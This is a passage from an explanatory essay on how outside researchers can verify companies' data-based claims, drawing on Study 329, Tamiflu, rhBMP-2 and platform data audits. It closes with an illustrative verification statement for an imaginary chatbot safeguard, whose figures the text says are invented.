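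It matters which records are missing as well as how many. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) used two test accounts to record what TikTok and Instagram recommended during election campaigns. The platforms' research tools could supply only about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts. The missing Instagram posts were largely due to a rule that excluded accounts with fewer than 25,000 followers. Meta has since lowered the limit to 100, which would exclude only 2.5% of the posts. On TikTok, 54% of political posts were still online at the last check, compared with 79% of other posts, so a study of the surviving posts would understate how much political content TikTok recommended. Two accounts can't represent all users, but a difference that large makes it unsafe to assume that records disappear at random.

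Reviewers can check the group sizes in a randomised experiment without an outside source. If each user had an equal chance of getting either of two versions of a product, the two groups should be nearly the same size. With 100,000 users, a split at least as uneven as 50,500 to 49,500 would happen by chance only about once in 640 experiments. A bigger imbalance suggests that the assignment wasn't random or that some users are missing from one group's records.

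This check exposed a fault in a public archive of more than 32,000 headline experiments by the media company Upworthy. As Matias (2024) explains, the researchers who compiled the archive had interviewed engineers, read the code that assigned the headlines and run simulations, but still missed the fault. Another scientist noticed it from the uneven groups. The likely cause was an outside company's web cache, which showed every visitor the same headline until it refreshed. The cache didn't appear in Upworthy's code. The problem affected 22% of the experiments. Seven teams that had published causal findings from the archive reran their work without the suspect experiments, and none of their findings changed materially.

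### The procedure in order

Although completeness is the first thing to check in the data, researchers should write their plan before they open the files.

1. Register the plan. Researchers deposit a dated plan with a public registry, such as the Open Science Framework. It states the claim, the main measure, the result that would refute the claim, and how much missing data would stop the study. If they need to see real records to write working code, they can explore a random tenth of the data and save the rest for the test.
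2. Check completeness against an outside total. They also count the records by day, country, product and age group, and look for categories that should exist but don't, such as users whose age is unknown.
3. Rerun the company's analysis with its own code, definitions and labels. If the result differs from the published figure, the researchers find out why before they change anything. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a later difference comes from a new method or an old mistake.
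4. Relabel a random sample. At least two qualified people label it without seeing the company's labels or knowing which period each record comes from. The researchers then correct the company's figures for the errors they find.
5. Vary the definitions and periods. The plan lists the reasonable alternatives, and the paper reports the result of every one. Three definitions of suicidal intent, three lengths of comparison and two ways of counting give 18 results. If a safeguard reduces bad replies by 40 to 70% in all of them, its benefit doesn't depend on those choices, although the exact percentage does. If the benefit disappears in half of them, the company's claim depends heavily on choices that it made. The 18 results use the same conversations, so they aren't 18 separate confirmations.
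6. Invite the company's reply. It gets the draft and the code, with a fixed deadline. The researchers correct factual mistakes, list the changes and publish the reply. This can strengthen a result, as when Facebook's staff repeated the fake-news analysis on the corrected data and got the same answer as Allen and colleagues. TikTok, by contrast, received Entrena-Serrano and colleagues' report in advance but had given no public explanation for the missing videos when it came out.
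7. Report everything, including the checks that failed and any departure from the plan. The researchers publish their code and totals, and say which parts of the conclusion rest on the company's word.

### Study 329 and the value of relabelling

Relabelling changed how a drug's harms appeared in Study 329, an antidepressant trial by SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK. *Duty to Warn* reports that the trial compared paroxetine (93 patients), the older drug imipramine (95) and a placebo (87) in depressed adolescents. Martin Keller and colleagues reported in 2001 that paroxetine was effective and generally well tolerated. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* reports that a ghostwriter at a medical communications company had produced all the drafts.

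In *Restoring Study 329* (2015), Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues reanalysed the trial using the outcomes in its protocol. After eight weeks, patients had improved by 10.7 points on the main depression scale with paroxetine, 9.0 with imipramine and 9.1 with placebo. Differences that small could easily be due to chance. The 2001 article had emphasised four other measures on which paroxetine did better. An earlier review of company documents had found that the trial tested at least 27 outcomes.

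The company had coded some suicidal events under milder terms such as "emotional lability". The 2001 article reported 5 patients on paroxetine with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour. The reanalysis counted 11 on paroxetine and at most 2 on placebo.

*Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* notes that the reanalysts read the original case report forms of 34% of the patients. They chose mainly patients who had left the trial early, plus a few they already knew to be suicidal. This is an efficient way to find hidden harms, but it can bias a comparison if the researchers read more forms from one group than another. Here, 28% of the paroxetine patients and 24% of the placebo patients had left early, a difference much too small to explain 11 cases on paroxetine against 2 on placebo. A random sample would still have been better for estimating how often the company mislabelled events. The team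 could read the forms only through a remote viewing system, and needed about 1,000 hours to read a third of them.

Such findings also affect later research. *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder* (Gong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examined how much older trials with serious data problems had influenced the overall estimates for these drugs.

### Tamiflu and the choice of patients

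Governments stockpiled the flu drug oseltamivir, sold as Tamiflu, partly because a 2003 article reported that it cut hospital admissions by 59%. The article combined ten trials by the manufacturer, Roche, only two of which had appeared in journals. A Cochrane review relied on the article until 2009, when a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that nobody could check the other eight trials.

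The Cochrane team asked Roche for the data. In December 2009 Roche promised the full trial reports, but it supplied only parts of them. The team got more from the European Medicines Agency, and the BMJ, a medical journal, campaigned publicly for the rest. Roche released the full reports to the team in 2013.

Jefferson, Jones and colleagues published their results from 20 Tamiflu trials in 2014. In adults, the drug shortened symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. The researchers found no reliable evidence that it reduced hospital admissions. It seemed to reduce pneumonia, but not in the trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form. The drug caused nausea in about one patient in 28 and vomiting in one in 22.

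A year later, Dobson and colleagues reanalysed Roche's data on individual patients from nine trials in adults. They worked for a group that had received funding from Roche. Among all patients, symptoms ended about 18 hours sooner with Tamiflu, nearly the same as in the Cochrane review. But among patients with confirmed flu, 0.6% of those on Tamiflu went to hospital, compared with 1.7% on placebo.

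The disagreement is mostly about which patients to count. Counting only those with confirmed flu seems reasonable, because a flu drug can't help people who don't have flu. The Cochrane team objected that Tamiflu may interfere with the antibody response that some tests use to confirm an infection, so the confirmed patients in the two groups may not be comparable. Hanula and colleagues (2023) later combined 15 trials of outpatients with confirmed flu and found no clear reduction in hospital admissions, though their margin of error allowed for a modest one. The evidence on admissions now favours the Cochrane team's more cautious conclusion. Researchers would face the same problem with a chatbot if a safeguard changed which conversations the classifier flagged.

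### Two reviews of the same Medtronic data

Medtronic's bone-growth protein, rhBMP-2, helps surgeons fuse bones in the spine. The first 13 industry-sponsored publications covered 780 patients who received it and reported no complications caused by the protein. After other surgeons challenged this, Medtronic gave its trial data to Yale's data-access project, which had two teams review the data separately. The teams, Simmonds and colleagues at the University of York and Fu and colleagues at Oregon Health & Science University, both published their reviews in 2013.

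| | York | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 12 randomised trials | 13 randomised trials and 31 cohort studies |
| Disability and pain after two years | Slightly better than with a bone graft, but too little to matter to patients | Similar |
| Successful fusion after two years | 12% higher | Similar |
| Cancer risk compared with a bone graft | 1.98 times as high (margin of error 0.86 to 4.54) | 3.45 times as high (1.98 to 6.00) |

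The teams agreed on the most important point, that patients who received the protein were not noticeably better off. They differed on whether it helped bones fuse and on the strength of the cancer evidence, which York called inconclusive. Oregon found an increased risk of cancer but cautioned that there were few cases. The teams' margins of error overlap a lot, so their results don't contradict each other. But a doctor who read only one review would have been too confident about the cancer risk in one direction or the other.

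### How often reanalysis changes the conclusion

Outside reanalysis may confirm company findings more often than it did in these cases. Ebrahim, Sohani and colleagues (2014) searched the medical literature for published reanalyses of randomised trials and found 37. In 13 of them (35%), the new interpretation differed from the original one. Nine of those 13 concluded that doctors should treat more patients, so most of the disagreements did not count against the treatment. Only 5 of the 37 reanalyses came from entirely independent teams.

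Naudet, Sakarovitch and colleagues (2018) chose the trials before they knew what a reanalysis would find. They asked for the data behind 37 trials in the BMJ and PLOS Medicine, two journals that require authors to share data. They obtained the data for 17 and fully reproduced the main results of 14. Two of the other three contained errors but led to similar conclusions, and the third didn't describe its methods well enough for the team to repeat the analysis.

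Selection probably explains much of the contrast. People tend to reanalyse a trial because they suspect a problem, and journals are more likely to publish a surprising result. Suppose researchers reanalyse 100 trials and reach a different conclusion in 10. If they publish all 10 of those but only a fifth of the 90 confirmations, 36% of the 28 published reanalyses will reach a different conclusion, although the true rate is 10%. Ebrahim and colleagues found almost exactly that 36% share. Selection was even stronger for Study 329, Tamiflu and rhBMP-2, because critics had raised doubts about all three before anyone got the data.

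The two studies also measured different things. Naudet and colleagues mostly repeated the original analysis, while many of the reanalyses in the other study changed the statistical method or the definition of the outcome. A simple rerun of the analysis might well have reproduced the favourable results in the 2001 article on Study 329, because the article's main problems were the choice of outcomes and the labels.

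Selection can also make trials look more reproducible than they are. Authors who are confident in their work may be more willing to share their data, so a reproduction rate of 14 out of 17 could overstate how reliable the rest are. Across all 37 trials, the share that would reproduce could be anywhere from 38%, if all 20 trials without data failed, to 92%, if they all succeeded.

Newer studies have found similar patterns. Siebert, Gaba and colleagues (2022) randomly sampled 62 main trials behind recent European drug approvals. They received data for only 10, after a median wait of 253 days, and reproduced the conclusions of all 10. In economics and political science, Brodeur and colleagues (2024) reran the analyses of 110 recent papers from leading journals. They reproduced more than 85% of the results but found coding errors in about a quarter of the papers. When they tried other reasonable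 methods, about 70% of the statistically significant results remained significant.

An outsider who gets a company's data should expect the arithmetic to usually be right. Mistakes are more likely to come from definitions, labels and missing records. Researchers should also publish the checks that a company passes, because otherwise the public will see only the failures.

### Reanalysts' own motives and choices

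Reanalysts can have an agenda too, as companies point out. Two members of the Study 329 team had worked as experts for lawyers suing over paroxetine. Roche indirectly funded Dobson and colleagues. One researcher on the fake-news analysis disclosed a significant financial interest in Facebook, and the analysis concluded that Facebook's dataset overstated the problem. None of this makes the results wrong, and Nielsen's independent data support the Facebook finding. But a reanalyst who wants a certain answer can choose definitions and time periods as freely as a company can.

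Even analysts with no stake in the answer can reach different conclusions from the same data. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams one dataset and asked whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine didn't. The estimated odds of a red card for dark-skinned players ranged from 11% lower than for light-skinned players to nearly three times as high.

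A registered plan limits analysts' choices, and it works better if the company comments on it before anyone sees the data, because the company can't easily reject the method later. As another safeguard, Siebert and colleagues had one researcher collect each trial's protocol and data, a second analyse them without access to the study reports, and two others compare the results. A chatbot study could use a similar safeguard by labelling the periods "A" and "B", so that the analysts don't know which came after the update.

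It also helps if both sides trust the organisation doing the reanalysis. In the 1990s, American industry groups demanded the data behind a Harvard study that linked air pollution to early death. Harvard gave the data to the Health Effects Institute, which the government and carmakers both fund. The institute's team checked the original records and tried many other statistical methods. The original study had found 26% higher mortality in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one. The reanalysis, published in 2000, found 28%, so critics could no longer plausibly blame the result on the Harvard team's choices.

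### Where the comparison with AI fails

Researchers reanalysing medical trials could draw on study protocols and regulators' files, which chatbot logs usually lack. The Study 329 team could look up in the trial's protocol which outcomes the company had planned to measure, and the Cochrane team could turn to a regulator's files when Roche held back information.

A late reanalysis of a drug trial could still help doctors because the drug stays the same, as paroxetine did between the 1990s and 2015. A chatbot company may replace its model during a wait as long as the 253 days for the European drug trials. A reanalysis would then show only whether the claim was true when the company made it.

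Product changes can also look like changes in users' behaviour. *Unexpected consequences of a simple threshold* tracked the Facebook link data in 46 countries from 2017 to 2021 and found nearly identical trends across very different countries. The likely cause was Facebook's changes to its news feed, which affected how many links reached 100 public shares. An apparent surge at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic was largely the end of a rise that had begun in mid-2019. A chatbot update that encourages longer conversations could similarly raise the number of flagged users.

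For a later reanalysis, the company would have to preserve the old model, its standing instructions, the classifier and a log of deletions along with the conversations. A chatbot company with hundreds of millions of users can often repeat an experiment within weeks, this time with a registered plan and an outside analyst, whereas a drug company may need years to repeat a trial.

### A model verification statement

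The following statement is for an imaginary chatbot company, and all the figures are invented.

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | The company said that its March update cut non-compliant replies to users with suicidal intent by 65%. |
| Completeness | The number of conversations was within 2% of the total implied by the company's published usage figures. Volunteers supplied 200 of their own conversations from the period, and 188 were in the data. Users had deleted 9 of the other 12, and the company could not explain the remaining 3. |
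| Reproduced | We ran the company's code on its own labels and got the same 65%. |
| Reanalysed | Two clinicians who did not know the dates read 1,400 random flagged conversations and found suicidal intent in 466, half of them from each period. They judged one random reply from each of these. Before the update, 23 of 233 replies were non-compliant, and afterwards 11 of 233 were. This is a 52% reduction, with a margin of error from 4% to 76%. |
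| Conclusion | The update probably reduced non-compliant replies. Our data are consistent with a 65% reduction, but also with a much smaller one. |
| Not tested | We did not examine temporary chats, conversations that the classifier missed, or whether fewer users came to harm. |
| Company's reply | The company corrected one date and disputed our definition of intent. Its full reply is attached. |
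| Taken on trust | We relied on the company's word that it removed no other records before we received the data, that its log of product changes is complete, and that it ran no other experiments on this safeguard. |
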